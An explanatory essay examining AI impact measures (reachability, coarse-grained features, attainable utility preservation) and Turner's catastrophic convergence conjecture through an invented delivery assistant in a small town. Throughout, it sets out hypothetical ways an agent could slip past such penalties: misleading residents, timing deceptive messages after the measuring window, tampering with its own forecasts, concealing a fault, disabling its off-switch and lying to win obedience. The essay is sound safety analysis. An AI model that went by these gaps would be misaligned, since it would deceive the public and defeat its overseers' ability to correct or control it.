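A designer could penalize the agent for the total amount of matter it moves, multiplied by the distance moved. A delivery van pushes aside several hundred kilograms of air every hundred metres. Reading a message presumably rearranges very little matter in the reader's brain, so the assistant would incur a smaller penalty for misleading 5,000 residents of the town than for driving the van down one street. Any penalty heavy enough to deter the deception would also stop the van from making deliveries.

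Small disturbances also grow. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that particles will be arranged differently depending on whether anyone switched the agent on, and that this difference compounds. In an example from Naiff and Goel, lifting a finger affects the weather, which delays a conception by a few seconds, so a different child is born and history changes. If a measure compares states far enough in the future, every action changes almost everything and gets close to the maximum penalty.

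A penalty that is the same for all actions can't guide the agent's choice between them. As in the earlier example of a useful and a catastrophic plan with equal impact, weighting the penalty heavily stops the agent from acting at all, while weighting it lightly lets the agent choose the catastrophic plan.

Lindner and colleagues call the first result an inaction incentive and note that it gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences. Making the agent worse at prediction wouldn't help, because it needs foresight to avoid harm. They add that a highly sensitive environment is less of a problem if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, set off large changes, because the agent can do its work without them. But an assistant that communicates with people has to send messages to do its work.

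### Billions of features

Armstrong and Levinstein's main remedy is *coarse-graining*. The designer describes the world by a long list of features and treats two worlds as the same if all their features match, so that it no longer matters whether an atom lies slightly to the left. Let V be a list of values for all the features, X the event that someone switches the agent on, and ¬X the event that nobody does. The penalty is

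R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where P(V | X) is the probability that the features take the values V if the agent is on, and the maximum runs over every possible list of values. R is 0 if switching the agent on makes no difference to these probabilities, and it can't exceed 1.

*The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) describes an early version of the idea and suggests features such as the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses and the number of captioned cat pictures that people view each minute. The agent only has to forecast these features, so nobody has to measure them. Their definitions don't have to be perfect either. For example, the closing number of a stock exchange can be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire.

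The list of features must include some that would change when the AI takes its first steps towards control, because an AI that already controlled the world could set any feature to its normal value. Designers must also leave out features tied too closely to the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI's own electricity consumption but would allow that of the surrounding county, where the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. By the same reasoning, designers would have to leave out the text of an assistant's messages and could register persuasion only through its effects on people.

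The formula can understate an agent's impact when the future is very uncertain. Suppose the world is equally likely to end up in any of a million cells (groups of worlds whose features match) without the agent, and in any of a million other cells with it. The agent has changed the future completely, but R is only one in a million, because no single cell's probability has changed by more than that. R approaches 1 when the agent makes a particular outcome almost certain, as an AI that filled the Earth with paperclips would, but an agent that left a society confused and unpredictable might score close to zero.

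Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work. One candidate is half the sum of the differences across all the cells, which is 1 in this example.

### The voter's breakfast

Coarse-graining alone doesn't remove chaos. Lindner and colleagues note that a tiny disturbance can eventually change features as coarse as the weather in a particular city. The agent isn't penalized for such changes because the calculation estimates each probability separately before subtracting one from the other.

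Suppose a hurricane will hit one of 100 coastal towns, and the agent has no idea which. Switching the agent on disturbs the air and will very probably change which town the hurricane hits. But each town's chance of being hit is 1% whether the agent is on or off, so the differences in probability are all zero. If the agent instead estimated how likely the outcome was to differ, it would get about 99% and be penalized for a hurricane whose path it could neither predict nor control. *The mathematics of reduced impact* therefore recommends calculating the probabilities first and subtracting last.

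The same calculation explains why Armstrong and Levinstein don't count the voter's breakfast as a high-impact event. Before the vote, the AI had no reason to think apricots would help Alice more than Bob. If it gave her a 50% chance of winning with either breakfast, the difference is zero, however important the election turns out to be.

Mass persuasion, by contrast, can incur a heavy penalty, because the agent can predict the total vote fairly well even though it can't tell which individuals will change their votes. In the invented referendum with one million voters, an assistant's slight nudge raised the share voting yes from 49.0% to 50.4%. If the agent can forecast this share with a standard error of one percentage point, it would give yes a 16% chance of winning without the nudge and a 66% chance with it. If the winner is the only feature, R is then about 0.5.

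A state-based measure can therefore register a disaster of persuasion while ignoring an accidental effect of a breakfast choice, provided it includes the right feature and the agent foresees the effect of its persuasion. If the agent could predict how apricots would affect this voter, the measure would penalize it for the breakfast too, which seems right if it chose them in order to elect Alice.

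An agent with poor foresight receives too small a penalty. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims seemed to be a by-product of making many claims. If an agent spread errors this way without predicting what people would come to believe, it would receive no penalty for them. An agent could also tamper with its own forecasts. Naiff and Goel think it would have a stronger incentive to do this than to tamper with a reward signal, because without the penalty, it could pursue its real-world goals with fewer restrictions.

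### The town, feature by feature

The formula for R treats two worlds as either the same or different, so a rise in belief from 10% to 11% may count as much as a rise from 10% to 60%. Naiff and Goel give a version that takes the size of the change into account:

D = E[max |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)|]

Here φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i after the action, φᵢ(b) is its value in the baseline, the maximum selects the feature that changed most, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The invented town involves no chance, so D is the largest difference. The bridge has a value of 1 if it stands and 0 if it doesn't, and each belief is measured as the share of the population that holds it.

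| Action | Physical features only | Belief shares added |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Break the bridge | 1 | 1 |
| Mislead | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inform | 0 | 0.5 |

If the measure includes only physical features, it assigns misleading people an impact of zero, so no penalty weight can deter the assistant from doing it. Adding the belief shares solves this problem, but the measure then penalizes informing people as much as misleading them. A weight large enough to stop the assistant from misleading people therefore also stops it from correcting false beliefs.

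The scores depend heavily on how the designer divides up and combines the features. If each resident's belief in F is a separate feature with value 0 or 1, persuading a single resident scores 1, the same as destroying the bridge. Telling one customer that a parcel has arrived would also score 1 if beliefs about parcels were on the list. If the score is the largest difference, an assistant that has moved one belief by 50 percentage points can also move a hundred others by the same amount without raising the score.

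The designer could add up the differences instead. With one feature for each resident, misleading the town would score 5,000 and breaking the bridge would score 1. With one feature for the whole population, the scores would be 0.5 and 1. By choosing the features, the designer sets how many people must be deceived to count as much as losing the bridge, and physics doesn't determine which choice is correct.

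### What the agent could still undo

Measures based on reachability don't require a list of features with a scale for each. They ask which states of the world the agent could still bring about. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

Reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum picks out the agent's best way of getting there. A state it can never reach has a reachability of 0. The simplest penalty, *unreachability*, is 1 − Reach(c, b), where c is the current state and b is the baseline state.

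Breaking the bridge gets the maximum penalty of 1 if the assistant can't rebuild it. Suppose the assistant could undo the false belief in F with five rounds of messages, each of which counts as a step. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for misleading people is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. With γ = 1, which ignores delays, the penalty is zero. But the assistant's reward depends only on deliveries, so it has little reason to send those messages. The residents may go on believing F indefinitely while the assistant receives almost no penalty, because it could have corrected them.

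The penalty also falls as the assistant becomes more persuasive. The penalty for misleading people would be 0.63 if the assistant needed 100 rounds to change their minds back, and 0.01 if it needed only one. An agent that could make a population believe anything within minutes would receive only a small penalty for any deception.

These figures assume a fairly coarse description of the town. If the description includes people's memories, the assistant can't restore the old state, because residents who stopped believing F would remember having believed it. Misleading them would then score 1, as would sending any message that someone remembers.

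Krakovna and colleagues found a physical version of this problem in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box to the right, where it can still be moved, or take a shorter route by pushing it down into a corner, where it is stuck. Either push leaves the agent on the other side of the box, unable to recreate the starting position, so both receive a penalty of 1. Agents with the unreachability penalty took the short route. By the same logic, an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred without increasing its penalty.

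*Relative reachability* corrects this by considering all states instead of only the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(Reach(b, s) − Reach(c, s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s in the set S, and |S| is the number of states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, and gains don't offset losses. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable. Agents with this penalty learned to take the longer, safe route.

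We can apply both measures to a simplified town in which the bridge either stands or doesn't, and most people either believe or reject each of F and G. That makes eight states. We assume the assistant can break the bridge in one step but never rebuild it, and can normally reverse the majority view on either F or G in five steps. The last two rows of the table describe changes of mind that nobody can reverse.

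| Action | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Break the bridge | 1 | 0.48 |
| Mislead | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Inform | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Mislead permanently | 1 | 0.49 |
| Inform permanently | 1 | 0.49 |

Relative reachability penalizes permanent deception about as heavily as the loss of the bridge. This is encouraging, because a quiet catastrophe consists largely of people losing the means to correct a false belief. The penalty depends on whether the town can still stop believing F, not on whether F is false. Unfortunately, this means it also applies when people learn something true so thoroughly that nobody could talk them out of it.

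The calculation also depends on what the assistant, rather than the residents, can undo. If the residents stop trusting their newspapers and one another but still trust the assistant, they can no longer correct F themselves. The assistant could still correct it in five steps, so the penalty stays at 0.02. Under this measure, a population that depended completely on one AI system would appear fully able to recover.

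*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related gap. An AI assistant can reduce a bystander's influence over what happens without making any state unreachable, because other people or outside forces may still bring that state about. In one example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate. Similarly, either candidate in an election might still be able to win even though the voters' own judgments no longer affected the result.

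The choice of baseline can also give the assistant a reason to undo its own work. Suppose its task is to correct the false belief in G, and the baseline is a world in which it never acted. After it has informed the residents and received its reward, it is still penalised for the difference from the baseline, so it has a reason to restore the false belief by misleading them. Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour, which they call *offsetting*, in an agent that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break.

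Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive. However, a rumour may spread for weeks after the assistant sends it, so designers also have to simulate what would follow from each choice if the agent then did nothing more. The agent receives the penalty for all the expected damage when it acts, and Lindner and colleagues point out that it then has no incentive to prevent that damage. In their example, an agent that goes shopping leaves the front door open, although closing it would stop the wind from knocking over a vase. Similarly, an assistant that had sent a false message would gain nothing by retracting it, and might incur a second penalty because the retraction also changes people's beliefs.

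Exact calculations are also impossible outside toy examples. If each of the town's 10,000 residents either believes or rejects one claim, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states, but someone or something has to choose those states.

### Whether choosing features already requires values

All these measures depend on decisions about what to include in the description of the world. If those decisions require knowledge of what people care about, the measures aren't value-agnostic after all. The argument that they do has three premises:

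1. Every action changes countless things, so a useful measure must ignore most changes or give them little weight.
2. The physical size of a change doesn't tell designers which changes to count.
3. Nothing else about a change tells them either, unless it refers to what people care about.

It is hard to deny that an impact measure must leave some features of the world out, since a measure that counts everything penalizes every action. Designers therefore need some information about human values to choose which features to count.

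The puzzle about planetary orbits, which Naiff and Goel take from Armstrong, supports the second, because a slight shift in the Earth's position displaces far more mass than killing every human would. The Earth weighs roughly ten trillion times as much as all the people on it, so moving it one metre counts as much as moving everyone ten billion kilometres, about twice the distance to Neptune. Armstrong adds that nobody would want the AI to kill everyone to balance the orbits more carefully. Restricting the measure to objects large enough to see doesn't help, because planets are large enough to see.

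The third premise is more doubtful. Krakovna offers some support for it on the podcast AXRP (2021), using another of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, nobody minds, but if it is special, the spill may matter a lot. A detailed description of the world could record what was in the bucket, but it would also record countless differences that matter to nobody. Krakovna isn't sure how much she likes the example, though she agrees with its conclusion.

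Turner argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that an event must make some physical difference to have an impact on someone, but that most physical differences have no impact. His counterexamples to one simple physical rule include losing your keys, having your heart broken and swallowing a pill that makes you think murder is acceptable.

A commenter on Turner's post suggests that the agent's own picture of the world could supply the features. A competent agent doesn't track the air it displaces, because the air doesn't affect its plans. If people matter enough to its plans that it might want to kill them, they must be prominent in its picture of the world. The same reasoning works for deliberate deception, since an agent that plans to mislead people has to represent what they believe. It works less well for an agent that changes people's beliefs incidentally. The delivery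 assistant might never represent F and still learn that certain messages bring in orders.

Another reply is to use broad, crude features, since the designer doesn't know exactly what matters. Naiff and Goel observe that people would regard the disappearance of the moon as a huge impact even if they cared nothing for the moon itself, because it would affect so many things they do care about. A feature can therefore serve as a warning sign without being valuable. They also note that overestimating impact is the safer mistake, since it only makes the agent less useful. People may also agree more about impact than about value. Naiff and Goel write that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful but disagreed about whether it was good.

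This reply deals quite well with the planets' orbits. Killing everyone would disturb nearly all of the billions of features on a varied list, including sewage, circuses and cat pictures, whereas a slow change in the orbits would disturb relatively few. A measure that counts how many features move far outside their usual range would therefore rate killing everyone as the larger impact, without the designer having to decide in advance that people matter more than planets.

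It helps much less with quiet catastrophes, which by definition cause no unusual amount of physical change until the damage is done. A false belief that doesn't yet affect anyone's behaviour doesn't change the sewage or the circuses. Designers could add cruder social features, such as the answers to every question that opinion pollsters ask. They would have to decide that beliefs matter, but not which beliefs are good. The argument from the three premises is therefore right that designers have to put in some information about values, but choosing the features might take only a little.

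Lindner and colleagues argue that current measures still need some notion of value to separate negative side effects from neutral and positive ones. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn from human feedback how much weight to give each state. Naiff and Goel propose a cautious rule for combining people's views, under which an act counts as impactful if it is impactful for anyone. This rule may work for invasions, but almost any change of opinion is important to somebody, so an assistant that followed it could hardly discuss politics, religion or medicine.

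### An answer that people read after the measuring ends

Even a perfect list of features is useless if the measurement stops too early. This problem came up when Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, discussed *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Yudkowsky objected that an AI heavily penalized for changing the world would try to cancel its accidental effects by force, perhaps by covering the planet in nanotechnology to keep everything on the course it would have taken without the AI.

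Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing. If its task can earn at most 1 point, it will never accept a penalty of more than 1. Designers therefore only need a measure that gives planetary nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 and gives some useful plan a penalty smaller than the points it earns. He suggested putting the AI in an insulated box and counting only its effects on the world outside during the next hour. At the end, the operators would sterilize the box and look at the answer inside.

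Yudkowsky then imagined that the AI answers yes to a mathematical question. Reading the answer makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To restore the baseline, the AI breaks out and destroys Florida. Christiano answered that the AI couldn't predict what a sneeze would do to the weather, so the sneeze wouldn't change the probabilities it compares. But another participant pointed out that an answer can have large and quite predictable effects. A yes might amount to a proof that leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy.

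Christiano's design avoids a penalty for such effects only because nobody reads the answer until the hour is over. This protects harmful answers as much as useful ones, because the measure scores an honest proof and a message designed to deceive the operators the same while they are still inside the box. Christiano acknowledged that the AI might choose its answer maliciously and was very sceptical that anyone could prevent this. Yudkowsky argued that the time limit, the short answer and the destruction of the computer provided the arrangement's safety, and that the impact measure contributed nothing.

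The delivery assistant could exploit the same gap by scheduling its misleading messages to arrive just after the measuring period. Belief in F would still be 10% when that period ended, so the penalty would be zero even if belief shares were on the list. A longer period would include the harm, but it would also include everything people did with a useful answer.

Armstrong and Levinstein make a similar exemption openly, in what they call an "unsafe output channel". If O is the AI's message, they change the penalty to

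R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

The comparison is now with a world in which the AI was off and a random process happened to produce exactly the same message. The message's effects on its readers occur in both worlds, so they cancel out. The penalty still discourages the AI from seizing a power station, but it doesn't limit what the AI can achieve by writing. They say that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

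They also describe a narrower exemption, which covers a desired result instead of the message. If the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, they compare the world where its advice succeeds with one where a random choice happened to succeed. For the delivery assistant, they could compare the town with one where deliveries went equally well by luck. Residents of that second town would have no particular reason to believe F, so a campaign to spread F would again count as a difference, provided that belief in F was one of the features. Designers must be able to specify the result in advance, and it must be one that could plausibly have happened without the AI. These conditions are much easier to meet for parcels and stocks than for an assistant that answers whatever people ask.

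## Measures based on the agent's own power

State-based measures can register mass deception only if designers include people's beliefs in the description of the world. Power-based measures don't need such a description. They measure how well the agent itself could achieve various goals, on the assumption that it can't do great damage without gaining or losing abilities.

Turner introduced the best-developed of these measures, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). He started from the idea that a bad impact is a fall in people's ability to achieve their goals. Measuring that ability looked complicated, so he measured the agent's instead. This works well for a broken bridge, because people and delivery robots use the same bridge. It may work less well for beliefs, because people act on their beliefs but the agent may have no use for them.

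### How the penalty works

Turner calls the extra goals that the designer gives the agent *auxiliary goals*, and each has its own reward. For goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as it could, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The agent only calculates how well it could do at these goals and doesn't pursue them.

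Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty as

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step and the sum runs over the auxiliary goals. Because of the vertical bars, a gain in ability counts as much as a loss. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − μ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s)

where R is the task reward, μ is the weight of the penalty, and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability if it does nothing. The division is there because the units of reward are arbitrary. If a designer switched the auxiliary rewards from pounds to pennies, the penalty and the scale would both grow a hundredfold and the result would stay the same.

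An action that leaves the agent unable to achieve anything therefore has a scaled penalty of 1. In the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. Agents with μ above 1 never finished their task that way. The penalty for gains has no such ceiling. For example, an agent that triples all its abilities has a scaled penalty of 2.

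Turner suggests that random auxiliary goals work because power is useful for almost any goal. An agent that acquires money, energy or helpful people therefore changes most of its Q values at once. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that even one random goal was enough to prevent many side effects in large worlds built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules.

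AUP also has practical problems. Overman and Bayati note that the agent must calculate its best possible performance on every auxiliary goal. They also note that AUP offers no principled way to choose μ and no guarantee about how often harmful actions get through.

### Scoring the town's messages

Suppose the delivery assistant in the town with one bridge has three auxiliary goals: reaching houses on the far bank, keeping its batteries charged, and visiting as many streets as possible. If it waits, it could earn 10 points for each, so the scale is 30.

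If the assistant breaks the bridge, it has to take a long detour to the far bank, and its score for the first goal falls to 4. Its batteries are unaffected, but its score for the third goal falls to 8 because some streets are now hard to reach. The changes total 8, so the scaled penalty is 8/30, or about 0.27. The measure registers the loss of the bridge even though none of the goals is to keep it standing.

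Now suppose that the false claim F is about the town's finances. Residents who believe it vote differently but treat the assistant as before. The assistant could still earn 10, 10 and 10, so the penalty for misleading the residents is zero.

Another lie gets a very different score. Suppose a storm warning makes residents willing to follow instructions for one day, and the assistant falsely tells them that the council has put it in charge. They clear the roads, offer it their power sockets and open their private streets, and they keep obeying it after the storm. The assistant's attainable rewards rise to 14, 12 and 16. The changes add up to 12, so the penalty is 12/30, or 0.40.

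| Action | Far bank | Batteries | Streets | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Break the bridge | 4 | 10 | 8 | 0.27 |
| Mislead residents about F | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Inform residents about G | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mislead residents into obeying it | 14 | 12 | 16 | 0.40 |

If misleading people would earn the assistant an extra 0.5 points of task reward, any μ above 1.25 deters it from the lie about being in charge, but no μ deters it from spreading F. The assistant can now correct the false belief in G without a penalty, which it couldn't do when the measure counted belief shares. There is no penalty because AUP registers neither the correction of G nor the spreading of F.

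These measures register persuasion only when it changes what the agent can do. They usually register beliefs about the agent, and beliefs that lead people to give it money, access or help. They don't register beliefs that only change what people do with their own lives and institutions, however much damage those beliefs cause. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are true. It would also be 0.40 if residents had given the assistant the same access because it honestly showed them an excellent safety record.

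Penalizing losses as well as gains can even favour a lie over an admission. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers using a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on. Suppose the assistant has a fault, and there is an 80% chance that residents will leave it on if it says nothing. A false reassurance would raise that chance to 95%, and the penalty would be 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19. If an honest admission lowered the chance to 50%, the penalty would be 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38. Silence would carry no penalty. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists concealment among the known ways to game the penalty, and concedes that an agent would do small bad things only when practically sure that nobody would find out.

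To guard against such tricks, Turner proposes penalizing any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its task goal. This would stop the assistant from spreading F for no reason, but not if spreading F won it deliveries, which is when it has a motive.

### Adding goals about beliefs

A designer could try to close the gap by adding a fourth auxiliary goal, which gives 10 points as soon as most residents reject F. If the assistant waits, most residents already reject F, so the scale rises to 40. If the assistant misleads them, it could change their minds back in five rounds of messages. If each round of delay reduces the reward by 1%, it could then earn 10 × 0.99⁵, or about 9.5 points. The penalty is therefore about 0.012, compared with 0.25 if nobody could ever change the residents' minds back.

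Relative reachability gave a similarly small penalty because, as with AUP, the agent's own skill at persuasion makes the damage look reversible. This measure is a special case of AUP with one auxiliary goal for each state of the world and no penalty for gains.

The designer also had to know that F mattered, and a theorem in *Towards a New Impact Measure* removes that requirement only in principle. Under the theorem, an action that changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal must also change its ability to achieve at least one other. If spreading F made the assistant better at deliveries, its ability to achieve some auxiliary goal would therefore change too. But that goal could be any that a computer can evaluate, and the theorem sets no minimum size for the change. The change could easily go undetected with three auxiliary goals, or with the 30 that Turner and colleagues used by default.

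### Abilities the agent already has

The 0.40 penalty for making residents obey depends on the assistant having only one day to persuade them. If it could persuade them just as easily tomorrow, the rewards it could attain after waiting would include nearly all the benefits of their obedience.

Turner and colleagues found this problem in a gridworld where an agent had two steps to disable its off-switch. If a single auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and later points are discounted by 0.4% a step, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points in total. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is the difference, only 1 point, even though an agent that never disables the switch is shut off for good. The version of AUP that compared only one step ahead disabled the switch.

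Comparing the two courses of action further into the future corrects this example because the agent's chance to disable the switch runs out, but a chance to persuade people may never run out. With the same discount, waiting one step reduces the value of the residents' obedience from 42 points to about 41.8, and the scaled penalty for persuading them falls from 0.40 to 0.004. The measure may penalize the agent for acquiring the ability to persuade people, but it hardly penalizes the agent for using that ability.

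In 2020 Turner proposed a revised penalty that deals with this:

μ × max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) ÷ (V(now) − Q(now, ∅))

V is the most reward the agent could collect for its *own task* from a given state, excluding anything it earns during the step itself, and Q is defined as before but for the task. This penalty drops the auxiliary goals and counts only gains, so it no longer penalizes an honest admission. The divisor is what the agent would lose by waiting one step. If obedient residents raise the assistant's future deliveries to 14 points, persuading them today instead of tomorrow gains it about 0.06 points, and waiting loses it about the same amount. The ratio is therefore close to 1, about as high as this penalty normally goes.

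The revised penalty is still zero for spreading F unless this makes the assistant better at future deliveries. Even a profitable lie can go unpenalized if the profit is immediate, such as a single extra order today. Krakovna objected that the penalty directly opposes the agent's own task, so the agent will either do nothing or simply pursue its reward, depending on μ. At the time, the penalty had been tested only in one gridworld with an off-switch. Turner granted that the specific equations had problems but thought the idea behind them, achieving a goal without becoming more able to achieve it, could still be sound.

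Any measure tied to the agent itself also has a gap. Naiff and Goel observe that the agent could convince people to do things it is not allowed to gain the ability to do.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's best defence is that the measure doesn't have to register every harm if it removes the agent's reason for causing harm. An AI system that turns the planet into paperclips takes control because control lets it make more paperclips, not because it is hostile to people. The *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, which Turner published in 2020, generalizes this example. It says that when the best way to pursue a goal that conflicts with people's goals is catastrophic, the reason tends to be that the catastrophe gives the agent power. If so, an agent that gains nothing from power would have no motive to cause a catastrophe.

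The conjecture rests on two sub-claims:

1. If people keep control over the future, they can still get a reasonable amount of what they want.
2. Realistically, agents take control away from people only to gain power for their own goals.

The argument requires power to be the *only* important motive for catastrophic plans. One reader illustrated this with people teleported to the moon, who would tend to die from lack of oxygen but wouldn't necessarily survive if they had it. Turner confirmed that he meant the stronger claim that a catastrophic plan is optimal only because it brings power, except when harm is itself part of the goal.

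In 2020 he gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true and, if it was true, an 85% chance that an agent that actually avoided gaining power would not cause a catastrophe. Together these imply about a 60% chance that both are true. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

The first sub-claim depends on a distinction between two kinds of catastrophe. An *objective catastrophe*, such as an asteroid strike, destroys the ability of many different agents to get what they want, whether they are humans, trout or paperclip makers. A *value-specific catastrophe* is terrible only for agents with particular goals. For example, a single tied shoelace is a catastrophe for an agent that cares only that nobody has ever tied a shoe.

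Turner thinks that most human catastrophes are objective. What people value is complicated, and a small mistake in describing it could leave out something essential. But people's ability to get what they value is less fragile. If they have energy, resources, time and competence, they can build a better future even after a serious setback, because most of what they care about adds up across times and places. For example, a bad decade in one country doesn't make a good decade elsewhere worthless.

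A measure of the agent's power could protect people without any information about their values, because people can look after their values themselves if the agent doesn't take what they need to pursue their goals.

### A misled town that still votes

The first sub-claim is hardest to defend when a population keeps every formal power but no longer knows how to use it. Suppose the town votes once a year between budget A, which is worth 10 points a year to the residents by their own standards, and budget B, which is worth 2. Belief in F makes B look better. Nobody has interfered with the ballots, and the residents can choose A at any vote.

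The most they could get over ten years is 100 points. If they vote for B once, notice that it has gone badly and switch, they get 92. This is the kind of setback Turner has in mind, and the sub-claim holds up well. But if they never connect the bad results with the budget, perhaps because the source that told them F also explains the results away, they vote for B every year and get 20.

The people concerned have lost no attainable utility in the technical sense, because it is defined by the best plan available to them, and they can vote for A every year. The definition leaves out whether they could work out that this is the best plan.

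Whether the sub-claim is true therefore depends on what "control" means. If it means only legal and physical control, the sub-claim is false, because the residents have that control and still lose four-fifths of what they could have had. If it also includes being able to find out the truth and act on it, the sub-claim is much more plausible, but then the assistant has taken some of the residents' control by misleading them.

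Turner probably intends something like the second meaning, since he includes competence among the things people need to build a better future. On that reading, the first sub-claim holds, because the deception counts as a loss of human control. But the measure doesn't register that loss, because the assistant's own abilities are still 10, 10 and 10. The argument then depends on the second sub-claim, that an agent would cause such a loss only if it gained power by doing so.

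### A trauma that affects only people

Turner discusses a case with the same structure, in which a psychologically traumatic event leaves humans unable to get what they want but doesn't affect trout, AI systems or anyone else. This seems to be a value-specific catastrophe, which would make it a counterexample to the view that human catastrophes are mostly objective.

Turner replies that the event shows how delicate human psychology is, but not whether human goals are delicate. Traumatized people would also be worse at building red cubes, reliably looking at blue things and staying alive. They have lost power in general, not just the ability to achieve what they value.

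A penalty that tracks the agent's own abilities can miss a loss of people's abilities. If people's attainable rewards for three goals fell from 10 each to 2 each while the AI system's stayed at 10 each, attainable utility preservation (AUP) would give a penalty of zero. The agent's abilities are a good stand-in for people's when an event damages something they share, such as a bridge or the climate, but a poor one when the damage is to people's minds.

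AUP's success in the Game of Life worlds doesn't settle the question either. Turner describes the agent there as people's only means of acting on the world, so it preserves their abilities by preserving its own, but the residents of a town can act for themselves. Krakovna was also uneasy about relying on power-seeking in those worlds. If she cared only about green patterns and the agent permanently destroyed them all, it would hardly comfort her that the agent hadn't sought power.

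Deception may be harder to register than trauma. Misled residents can still build red cubes and look at blue things as well as before. If F is relevant to 5 of 100 possible goals, their average ability to achieve those 100 goals falls by at most 5%, even if the five are the ones they care about most. By Turner's test, such a deception looks more value-specific than the trauma does. The deception comes closer to an objective catastrophe if people also lose the means to correct their beliefs, because they will need accurate beliefs for almost anything they try to do later. Even a measure computed from people's power would therefore have to account for what they know.

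### Accidents, malicious goals and many agents

Turner names several kinds of catastrophe that the conjecture doesn't cover. Each of them is a larger exception for persuasion than for physical disasters.

He considers a single capable agent and sets aside *structural risk*, the wider consequences of many people deploying similar agents. That excludes most cumulative catastrophes. If 50 copies of the delivery assistant each mislead 100 residents about F, each copy's penalty is zero, and so is the total.

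He also makes an exception for "evil" goals, which value harming people for its own sake. Parties, advertisers and governments routinely set goals about what other people should believe, and can do so without malice, whereas few designers would write a goal that rewards destroying bridges. Suppose a party runs the assistant and gives it 1 point for every resident who comes to believe F. Persuading 5,000 people earns 5,000 points, and the three auxiliary goals don't change. The revised penalty doesn't help much, because it leaves out immediate reward. Turner credits the researcher Evan Hubinger with observing that this omission is safe only if an agent that grabs immediate reward is safe.

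Accidents are the exception that has drawn the most criticism. Turner acknowledges that an AI system could trigger a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid, without wanting power. He claims that power explains why catastrophic plans tend to be *optimal*, whereas an accident is usually a mistake from the agent's point of view too.

Krakovna doubts that the distinction is so clear. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change can happen without anybody taking over the world, and the world is fragile enough that a very capable system could cause one of them as a side effect. She imagines an AI system that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. Turner's revised measure would penalize the system for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its task, but not for causing the pandemic.

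One sympathetic reviewer thought the conjecture had its priorities right, because preventing AI systems from causing catastrophes on purpose matters more than guaranteeing that they never make mistakes. This is reasonable for an escaped virus, which the system's designers didn't want and its reward didn't favour, but less so for persuasion. If false claims win orders, an assistant that spreads them is doing its task in the way that earns the most reward. It isn't making a mistake by its own standards, or seeking power. The second sub-claim depends on how often AI systems behave like this, which is an empirical question.

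### What a penalty does during training

Turner has since qualified a premise of the whole argument, that a reward specifies what the agent wants. In a note he later added to his posts on the conjecture, he says that they rely on this view, which he now considers a misconception. He argues that in many training methods, reward works more like a setting that controls how strongly each experience changes the system. It strengthens whatever habits of thought produced the rewarded behaviour, and the trained system need not care about the reward itself.

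If this is right, subtracting a penalty for power makes some behaviour less common during training without giving the agent the aim of avoiding power. The agent may or may not avoid power in situations it hasn't met before. Designers might then learn little about the system they have built from conclusions about what an ideal maximizer of the penalized reward would do.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, says that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that a broad range of learning algorithms do aim at reward. It asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones do.

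On the older view, a large enough penalty gives the assistant a lasting reason not to tell the lie about being in charge. On Turner's later view, the penalty discourages this lie only if the assistant tries something similar during training, and even then the effect may not carry over to a new town or a different emergency.

Both views lead to the same result for the lie about the town's finances. The penalty is zero, so the assistant's reward is the same as it would be without an impact measure. If spreading F wins deliveries, an assistant that aims at reward has a reason to spread it, and an assistant shaped by reward will learn to spread it.

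## Whether AI systems manipulate people without seeking power

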